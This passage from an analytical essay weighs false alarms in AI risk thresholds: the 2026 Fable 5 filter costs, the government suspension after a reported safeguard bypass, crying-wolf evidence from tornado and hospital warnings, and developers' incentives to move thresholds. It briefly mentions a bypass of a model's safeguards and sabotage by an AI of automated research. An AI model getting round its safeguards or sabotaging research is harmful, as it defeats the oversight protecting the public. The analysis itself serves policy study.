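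Whether any of the blocking of benign requests resulted from a false alarm depends on the threshold. Anthropic's assessments showed that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. If so, the model needed biology filters, and the blocked benign requests were a side effect of a warranted restriction. But Anthropic had also judged the model to be below CB-2, its higher biological threshold. If that judgment was right, any blocking that Anthropic added only in case the model had reached CB-2 guarded against an ability the model lacked, and the benign requests lost to that extra blocking were the result of a false alarm.

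### Whether broad filters allowed an earlier release

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends accepting a broad biology filter in order to release the model early. It argues that the alternative was to hold the model back until the filters were better, which would have delayed it for everyone by weeks or months.

A rough calculation supports this. Fable 5 was available for about 40 days, excluding the suspension, before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August. Suppose the filters sent 5% of sessions to Opus throughout that period. Holding Fable 5 back would have sent every session to Opus or a similar model, so users lose about the same amount per affected session in either case. Forty days at 5% therefore equals a delay of two days. By this measure, users lost less in total from the broad filter than they would have from a one-week delay.

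The early release did little for biologists, but it left them little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have been using Opus either way. They have more reason to complain that Anthropic could have started work on a narrower filter sooner. For the August version, it rewrote the filter's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the filter over several weeks. If it had done more of this before June, it might have launched on the same day with fewer needless blocks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work depended on seeing what real users asked.

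Anthropic's argument also assumes that Fable 5 needed the broad filter. If it didn't, Anthropic could have released the model on 9 June with the old, narrow filter, and the extra blocks neither improved safety nor made an earlier release possible.

### How Anthropic changed the filters

Anthropic made the filters stricter once and then relaxed them twice.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
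|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Filters fire in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Return of Fable 5 with an extra cyber filter | More interruptions to harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Launch of Fable 5.1 with a narrower cyber filter | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |

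After the August change, Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure gives some idea of how imprecise the launch filter was. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% because Anthropic came to regard those requests as safe to answer, about 85% of the original fallbacks were unnecessary by its own later standard, even if Anthropic was right about the model. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, in which case the fall in all biology fallbacks would be smaller.

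The effect of an 85% cut in biology fallbacks on a product's total fallbacks depends on the share that involve biology. If biology accounted for 60% of fallbacks in a chat app and 10% in a coding tool, the cut would reduce total fallbacks by 51% in the app and 8.5% in the tool.

The September figure reflects two changes. Anthropic made the cyber filter more precise, and it also began to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which it had blocked in June because such searches can help attackers as well as defenders. In signal detection terms, the first change improved the test and the second moved the cutoff. Users benefit from both, but moving the cutoff also lets through some requests that might be harmful. Work such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission, still goes to Opus. The filters remained more likely to fire than those on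 Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with greater cyber ability.

A developer can also reduce needless blocking by checking who the user is. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, to security specialists and life scientists it has vetted. Approved users keep most of the uses they would otherwise lose, but they have to apply and wait. At the September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, so a qualified laboratory elsewhere could not get access this way.

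### The suspension of June 2026

Soon after Fable 5's launch, Amazon reported a way to bypass its safeguards, first to Anthropic and then to the US government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. Just after five that afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls.

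Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. US export law treats access by a foreign person inside the country as an export, so the rule covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide that night but kept its other models available.

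Two days later, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models, including a Chinese one, had equivalent abilities, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). They also wanted the government to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process. *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 100 signatories by 16 June. Some signatories sell security products and may have wanted the models for their businesses, but their work also put them in a good position to know what defenders had lost.

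*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic will bear these continuing costs even for models that prove to be safe.

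Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating such bypasses. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have let Anthropic and the government argue in June about specific ratings instead of about whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

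### Whether the suspension was a false alarm

An administration official told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, the government was right about the underlying model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. But Anthropic disputed that the public could access those capabilities through Fable 5.

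Anthropic's main evidence is its finding that three weaker models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could all match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 averted very little of the harm that someone could do with those results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

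This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake. Matching the results in one report also doesn't show what else an attacker might have obtained with the same bypass. According to We Got This Covered, Politico reported that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. But confirming that a bypass works doesn't show that it gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

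Better evidence for Anthropic comes from the department that imposed the controls. Researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government may have had another reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the officials had not raised this when discussing the bypass and the controls. If the suspicion was correct, it was a reason to restrict who could use Mythos more tightly, however well Fable 5's filters worked. There is too little public evidence to judge whether it was correct.

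The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the government acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company no details of the threat when they set the deadline. If the government mainly wanted to make Anthropic cooperate, the order is weak evidence of how dangerous officials believed Fable 5 to be.

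The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added a new filter, so the decision doesn't show whether the danger was real. The government may have concluded that a real danger was gone, or that the danger was never serious. On the public evidence, the fear that Fable 5 had given the public Mythos-level cyber abilities looks like a false alarm, but the government's concern about the underlying model was reasonable.

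Even if the alarm was true, the restriction was badly matched to the danger. Export controls separate users by nationality rather than intent, and in practice they took the models away from American defenders too. A filter aimed at the reported technique eventually replaced the controls and was much less disruptive. The extra disruption came from choosing the wrong restriction, and would have occurred whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous. The controls may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review criticises it for targeting the models rather than particular outputs.

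### What the restrictions cost in money and research

There is no known measurement of the suspension's economic cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing names the June controls as an example of a business risk, but the article gives no figure for lost sales.

Anthropic's accounts don't show the loss either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew faster, so it doesn't explain the slowdown. Nobody outside the company knows what percentage of revenue it lost during the suspension. At the second quarter's average rate, Anthropic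 took in about $2.3 billion over 18 days, so each 1% lost would have cost it about $23 million.

Lost revenue would also be a poor measure of the harm to society. A customer who switched to a rival's model for three weeks cost Anthropic money but may have lost little, while a security team without a good substitute may have lost much more than it would have paid Anthropic.

After the controls ended, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value in 90 days from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. The controls therefore mainly affected the worst cases in its model. These are predictions, and they cover only effects on the company and its investors.

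Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension also alarmed European businesses, which learned that a foreign government could, without warning or appeal, cut off a tool they used every day. A company that responds by paying for a second supplier bears part of the suspension's cost long after it ends, but no published total of such spending has been found.

The harm to security work is just as uncertain. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks or more. The harm comes from flaws they fixed late or missed as a result, not counting any they found with other tools. Estimating this harm would require knowing which flaws attackers exploited in the meantime.

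The available figures for medicine measure what the model can do rather than what patients lost. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped the company's specialists carry out parts of drug design about ten times faster, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. In later laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. But most biologists without access to Mythos still had Opus, so they lost only what Mythos could do beyond Opus. Design is also only one stage of developing a drug. If it took six months of a ten-year project, working ten times faster would save less than six months.

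Anthropic could measure the loss more directly through its access programme for life scientists. If more laboratories qualify than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare what the early and late groups achieve. This would show how much the filters hold back biologists' work. To attribute that loss to a false alarm, Anthropic would also have to establish that the model was below the threshold.

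## Whether false alarms make later warnings less believed

The harms described so far end when the restriction ends. A false alarm may also do harm later, if people who learned it was false pay less attention to the next warning. This is the crying-wolf hypothesis, named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy whose neighbours stop responding to his cries for help.

The hypothesis is a causal chain. People learn that an alarm was false, and they trust its source less. When the source later raises a true alarm, they ignore it or respond late, and they suffer harm that a prompt response would have prevented. Any of these steps can fail. People may never find out that the alarm was false, or they may decide that raising it was reasonable. They may also trust the source less but still take shelter, because sheltering takes little effort.

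The expected harm from credibility lost to a false alarm, K, is the chance that a true alarm follows, times the increase in the chance that people ignore it, times the harm done if they do. Suppose a true alarm has a 10% chance of following, the false one makes people 5 percentage points more likely to ignore it, and ignoring it is as bad as a false reassurance. If a false reassurance does 100 times the direct harm of a false alarm (a loss ratio of 100), K is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, or half the direct harm of the false alarm. Research on other kinds of warning can help estimate how much more likely people are to ignore a true alarm after a false one.

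### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the first large set of experiments on whether false alarms weaken later warnings in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, as measured by heart rate and skin conductance. Their fear fell more when the first threat had seemed likely and when the second resembled it. Telling participants why he had cancelled the first shock did not restore the threat's credibility.

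People who are less afraid do not necessarily protect themselves less. In some of the experiments, participants had three minutes, spread over three successive warnings, to protect themselves. Most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was key to how fear and protective behaviour are related, and went on to vary the time people had to decide.

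A more recent experiment measured spending instead of fear. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) gave online participants ten seasonal forecasts and a stock of points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Participants who often received false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was for a normal season, because they had stopped trusting such forecasts.

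People are partly right to respond less after false alarms, because a warning from a source that is often wrong contains less information. In laboratory tasks where half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many alarms unanswered, but they did so far less when they could check whether an alarm was real.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings in the United States provide the best field data, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of recent warnings that no tornado followed. They allowed for the tornadoes' strength, how common tornadoes were locally, and how much warning people had.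 Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

Simmons and Sutter linked false alarms to casualties but had no record of who took shelter. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe weather events and asked what they had done. People had done less to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The published coefficients imply that a share 10 percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

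Yet nearly two-thirds of residents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, even though more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict the ratio people perceived, and the perceived ratio did not predict their response. People might learn to respond less without being able to say how often warnings fail, or something else about these counties might explain the pattern. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

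*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. It used four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether respondents had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

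The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% ranges around Lim and colleagues' estimates imply that the odds of acting are between 6% lower and 15% higher when the false-alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher. That excludes the 18% fall in the earlier study. But the two studies used different questions. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent storm and found the larger effect when they analysed sheltering separately. Lim and colleagues asked about past warnings in general and counted collecting supplies as action. Their respondents also lived with very high false-alarm ratios, and about 30% were in counties where every warning had been false. If people's response falls mostly before the ratio reaches 50%, comparing places with ratios of 80% and 90% would not reveal the fall.

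The link between perceived false alarms and more action may arise because people who go down to the basement at every warning have more reason to remember the times nothing happened. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study that found the opposite: people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

There is better evidence that errors reduce trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. But they measured what people said they would do, and such answers can also point the other way. In the southeastern surveys, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them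 more critical. Respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm.

Evidence from other hazards is mixed. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier research on hurricanes and floods found no crying-wolf effect. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time. In Australia, Brenda Mackie found that warning fatigue reduced attention to bushfire warnings. But Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that the fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell, a pattern that a steady build-up of unneeded warnings would not produce.

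The clearest sign that people stop responding after false alarms comes from a single town, Carnation, Washington, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first alarm, in 2020, filled the roads with fleeing cars. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody else coming. However, a crew working on the system had set off the first alarm by accident, and people may forgive a forecaster's reasonable mistake more readily than a siren that sounds for no reason.

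The evidence suggests that frequent false alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat. There is little evidence about the effect of a single false alarm, and AI developers issue few alarms.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear many more alarms than the residents of any town. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

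Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This comes close to directly observing the chain's third step. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Some involved alarms that staff had switched off or set badly, so the count does not show how many people died because a nurse had stopped believing the monitor.

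Workload also complicates the comparison. A nurse with two patients in trouble hears more alarms and takes longer to reach each one, even if she believes them all. The hospital evidence is therefore more relevant to employees who review thousands of requests flagged by a model's filters than to a minister who hears one threshold verdict every few months.

### Adding credibility to the break-even rule

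If a false alarm costs C_alarm directly and K in lost credibility, the break-even probability becomes

p = (C_alarm + K)/(C_alarm + K + C_miss)

At a loss ratio of 100 and with no credibility cost, the probability needed to justify a restriction is about 1%. If the credibility cost K equals C_alarm, it is 2/102, or about 2%. Doubling the full cost of a false alarm therefore roughly doubles the required probability, but the developer should still restrict models that are very probably safe.

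Whether K changes a decision depends on how far the model's probability of danger is above the break-even point. The table uses the earlier example, in which 2% of models are dangerous and the test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. If K exceeds the value in the last column, given as a multiple of C_alarm, the developer should clear a model it would otherwise restrict.

| Evidence about the model | Probability of danger | Loss ratio | K needed to change the decision |
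|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Positive test | 14% | 100 | 15 |
| Negative test | 0.45% | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Positive test | 14% | 1,000 | 162 |

A modest loss of credibility can therefore tip a borderline decision, but only a very large one would justify ignoring a positive test. K also has a plausible limit. In the fable, the false alarms ensure that the villagers ignore a true alarm that is certain to come. If a single false alarm did that, and the later danger was as serious as the one now under review, K would equal C_miss and the break-even probability would be about 50%. The probability could be higher only if the false alarm made people ignore several later warnings, or one about a much greater danger.

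Data on tornado warnings allow a rough estimate of K. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. False alarms would account for about $2 billion of that. Tornadoes killed roughly 60 people a year in those years. Even if lost credibility caused half of those deaths, at $10 million a life it would cost $300 million a year, or 15% of the direct cost of the false alarms. K would be larger relative to the direct cost if the estimate included injuries or counted only the hours people actually spent sheltering. On these numbers, K is still more likely to be a fraction of C_alarm than 15 times as much.

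Reducing false alarms to protect credibility can mean missing more real events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%.

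Assuming at most one warning per tornado, false alarms fell from about 203 to 135 per 100 tornadoes, while unwarned tornadoes rose from 25 to 42. Forecasters avoided four false alarms for each extra miss. At a loss ratio of 100, that would be worthwhile only if K were at least 24 times the direct loss from a false alarm. Simmons nevertheless told the newspaper that, given the casualty figures, reducing false alarms had merit. The case for reducing them is much stronger when the reduction comes from better forecasting rather than a higher threshold for issuing warnings.

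Misses also damage credibility, so the formula should include that damage for both misses and false alarms. If both do equal damage, the K needed to overturn a positive test at a loss ratio of 100 rises from 15 to 18.

### Warnings that state a probability

A developer with a high loss ratio will raise mostly false alarms (86% in the earlier example), even if it estimates every model's risk correctly. Its credibility then depends on whether people understand that its alarms were never confident predictions of danger. In the forum post *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy reports a 5% chance of a wolf, no wolf appears, and the villagers call him an alarmist.

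A false alarm gives listeners little reason to doubt a developer's later warnings if the developer had put the chance of danger low. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or to be a source of hype whose warnings come true only 1% of the time. If the developer gives a 14% chance of danger and the model proves safe, the listener's confidence that the developer is reliable should fall only from 50% to 46%. After five such false alarms, it should be 33%. But if the developer had given a 90% chance, a single false alarm should cut that confidence from 50% to 9%.

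Experiments with weather forecasts support stating probabilities in warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and complied with winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. By contrast, Lim and colleagues note in their review that lowering the rate of false alarms had no significant effect on compliance. Other experiments suggest adding a recommendation to the probability, because people given only the odds may not know what to do with them.

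AI developers seldom give a probability when they warn that a model may be dangerous. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra is compatible with either a 2% or a 60% chance. A number would be hard to defend, and outsiders could not check it for years. A developer that correctly gave each of ten models a 14% chance of being dangerous would still have a 22% chance of seeing all ten turn out safe.

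### When an averted danger looks like a false alarm

People can also lose faith in a warning that was correct. For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computer systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years and an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide finding and repairing the faults. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated or invented the problem.

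The Y2K faults were real, and some that programmers missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The sceptics' best evidence is that Italy and other countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, many of them depended less on computers, and they could fix some faults after they appeared. Settling the matter would require a comparison with what would have happened without any repairs, which nobody can observe.

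A restriction that prevents harm also damages the developer's credibility, because the developer appears to have worried about nothing. If warranted restrictions cause the same loss of credibility, K, as false alarms, the break-even probability becomes (C_alarm + K)/(C_alarm + C_miss). At a loss ratio of 100, a K of 13 would be enough to change the decision for the flagged model, compared with 15 when only false alarms reduce credibility.

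Developers can avoid some of this loss of credibility by recording the danger before they remove it. With the Y2K bug, a list of date faults that engineers had found and fixed was better evidence of the danger than an uneventful New Year. For AI, the equivalent is a working attack produced under controlled conditions, and OpenAI had evidence of that kind for Astra. Biological capabilities are harder to demonstrate because the most convincing proof would be the most dangerous to produce or publish.

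### Trust lost through reassurance

Officials who fear being accused of crying wolf may give reassurances that the evidence does not support. Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009, and a local technician who measured radon gas alarmed residents by predicting a large one. On 31 March the government convened a panel of experts in the city. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said in a television interview that there was no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that reasoning. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

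Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a strong tremor but had stayed inside because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. No one could have predicted the earthquake, but the officials could have said so and left people to follow their usual precautions.

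The British government did more lasting damage to trust by saying for years that beef was safe despite BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on television. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new human brain disease, which went on to kill 178 people in Britain.

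The public inquiry into the crisis, which reported in 2000, found that the government had not lied, since officials had believed the risk to humans was remote. But they had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they reassured the public too much. The inquiry also found that the crisis had damaged confidence in official statements about risk. By then Parliament had created the Food Standards Agency, partly to restore that confidence. The agency's creation shows how seriously politicians took the loss of trust, though it does not measure how much trust was lost.

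In both cases the authorities gave too much weight to the credibility they could lose by raising an alarm and too little to what they could lose by reassuring people. The experiment with seasonal forecasts suggests that after such a miss, people may protect themselves more, but they also stop believing true all-clears. After a miss by an AI developer, regulators could stop accepting its negative results and demand restrictions on safe models.

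### Warnings about AI since GPT-2

The best-known candidate for a false alarm in AI is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of holding back other researchers' work.

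The fear looks exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, but less so for later models, which write far more convincingly and which spammers and propagandists do use. OpenAI had also presented the staged release partly as an experiment in how to publish such models, but this was lost once headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The delay also did little direct harm, since it lasted nine months and the model had few commercial uses.

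People still bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model. Even so, governments and companies took later warnings seriously enough to make commitments in Seoul five years later. They might have done more without the GPT-2 episode, but there is no way to tell from one case.

Recent accusations of hype are often about motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to win regulations that would favour it. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded that the company was scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

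Neither accusation depends on an earlier warning having failed, so neither is evidence of a crying-wolf effect. A developer that profits from a reputation for powerful technology would face this suspicion even if all its earlier warnings had been right. The suspicion resembles the attitude of some people in Trainor and colleagues' survey, although weather forecasters, unlike AI developers, don't sell what they warn about. About 35% of respondents defined a false alarm as one issued without good cause, and a few spoke of forecasters lying to them.

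In June 2026 the US government raised the alarm about Fable 5 and many security professionals objected, a reversal of the usual roles. If the alarm was false, officials may have lost some credibility with the specialists whose help they would need in a real emergency. As in the laboratory tasks, though, people who can check an alarm have less need to rely on the record of whoever raised it, and most of the public cannot check.

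No published survey or experiment appears to have measured whether a false alarm about AI makes people less likely to believe the next one. Polls about trust in AI companies do not separate the effect of past warnings from other influences on trust. The closest experiments are three that Hoes and Gilardi published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its present harms, but they did not learn that a warning had proved false, so the experiments did not test the effect of a false alarm.

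Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing some participants an account of an AI warning that proved wrong, showing others one that proved correct, and then giving everyone the same new warning. They could also vary whether the first warning stated a probability and whether the company stood to profit from it. Such a test would measure belief among ordinary readers on the day of the survey, but the people who act on threshold verdicts are a few hundred officials, executives and engineers whose memories of earlier alarms go back years.

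## Why thresholds tend to move after alarms

A developer that wants fewer false alarms can improve its tests or change what counts as an alarm. Developers write their own thresholds and have a financial reason to raise them. They bear much of the loss from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a false reassurance falls on the public.

### Who pays for each error

The loss ratio used so far counts everybody's losses. A decision-maker that counts only its own has a private loss ratio:

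private ratio = L × (its share of the cost of a miss) / (its share of the cost of a false alarm)

Suppose the social loss ratio is 100, and the developer bears all of the loss from a false alarm but only 5% of the loss from a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its private loss ratio is then 5, so its break-even probability is about 17% instead of about 1%.

In the earlier example, where 2% of models are dangerous, a model flagged by the test has a 14% chance of being dangerous. That is far above society's threshold of 1% but below the developer's threshold of 17%, so a developer that considered only its own losses would clear every model, including those the test flagged. Over 1,000 models, the developer would lose 100 units by doing this, compared with 118 if it followed the test. Society as a whole would lose 2,000 units instead of 498.

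The result depends on what share of the losses the developer bears. For example, users and security teams bore part of the losses from Fable 5's suspension. If the developer bears only half the loss from a false alarm, its private ratio is 10, its break-even probability is about 9%, and it should follow the test after all. Many people at AI companies also care about harm to strangers, which raises the ratio they act on.

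Regulators have the opposite incentive, and drug approval is the best-known case. When an approved drug harms a patient, both the patient and the official who approved it can be identified, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug usually never learns that it would have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve.

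Suppose an AI regulator takes the blame for half the loss from a miss but only 5% of the loss from a false alarm. It would then weigh a miss 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, and would restrict any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Models that the test does not flag still have a 0.45% chance, so the regulator would restrict every model regardless of the test result. The developer would also ignore the test, but would clear every model.

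The regulator's incentive to be cautious is weaker once a product is on sale, because its users can complain if it is withdrawn, whereas a model held back before release has no users. Security professionals protested within two days of Fable 5's withdrawal because they had already used it.

### How the pressure can act

A developer that does not want to restrict a flagged model can avoid doing so without openly breaking its own policy. It can redefine the threshold so the model falls below it, or ask for a harder test and clear the model if it fails. It can treat ambiguous results as negative. It can also accept that the model crossed the threshold but weaken the required safeguards, or argue that restricting its own model is pointless when competitors sell similar ones.

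A threshold can move after an alarm without anyone acting in bad faith. The verdict depends on many small judgements, such as how to grade a borderline answer or how much weight to give a dissenting expert, and each might look reasonable to the person who made it. If four such judgements each halve the odds of danger, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 14% to about 1%, which is roughly the break-even point at a loss ratio of 100.

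### Anthropic's revisions in 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one before. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests on that schedule. Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

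That May, Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards without having worked out detailed warning signs for ASL-4, and critics objected. Anthropic answered that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but Anthropic had originally promised the tests as well, and a threshold without tests leaves more room for argument once a model gets close to it.

Anthropic made a second change on 14 May 2025, eight days before that release. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that the danger from automated research at this level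 came mainly from sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. They also pointed out that the standard had to last until models reached the next threshold, by which time the weights would be far more attractive to thieves. They suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. This mattered because Anthropic's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

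Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive for biological weapons but weaker for automated research, since a rival might well steal a model to speed up its own work. The timing of the revision is ambiguous. The previous major version had been in force for about seven months, so a revision on a random day would have had only about a 4% chance of falling in the last eight days before the release. But staff would be most likely to find requirements that make little sense when reading the standard closely to check whether they comply. Evidence that Anthropic met the old standard on 13 May would have removed the suspicion that it changed the standard because it could not comply, but outsiders had no way to check.

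### The February 2026 policy

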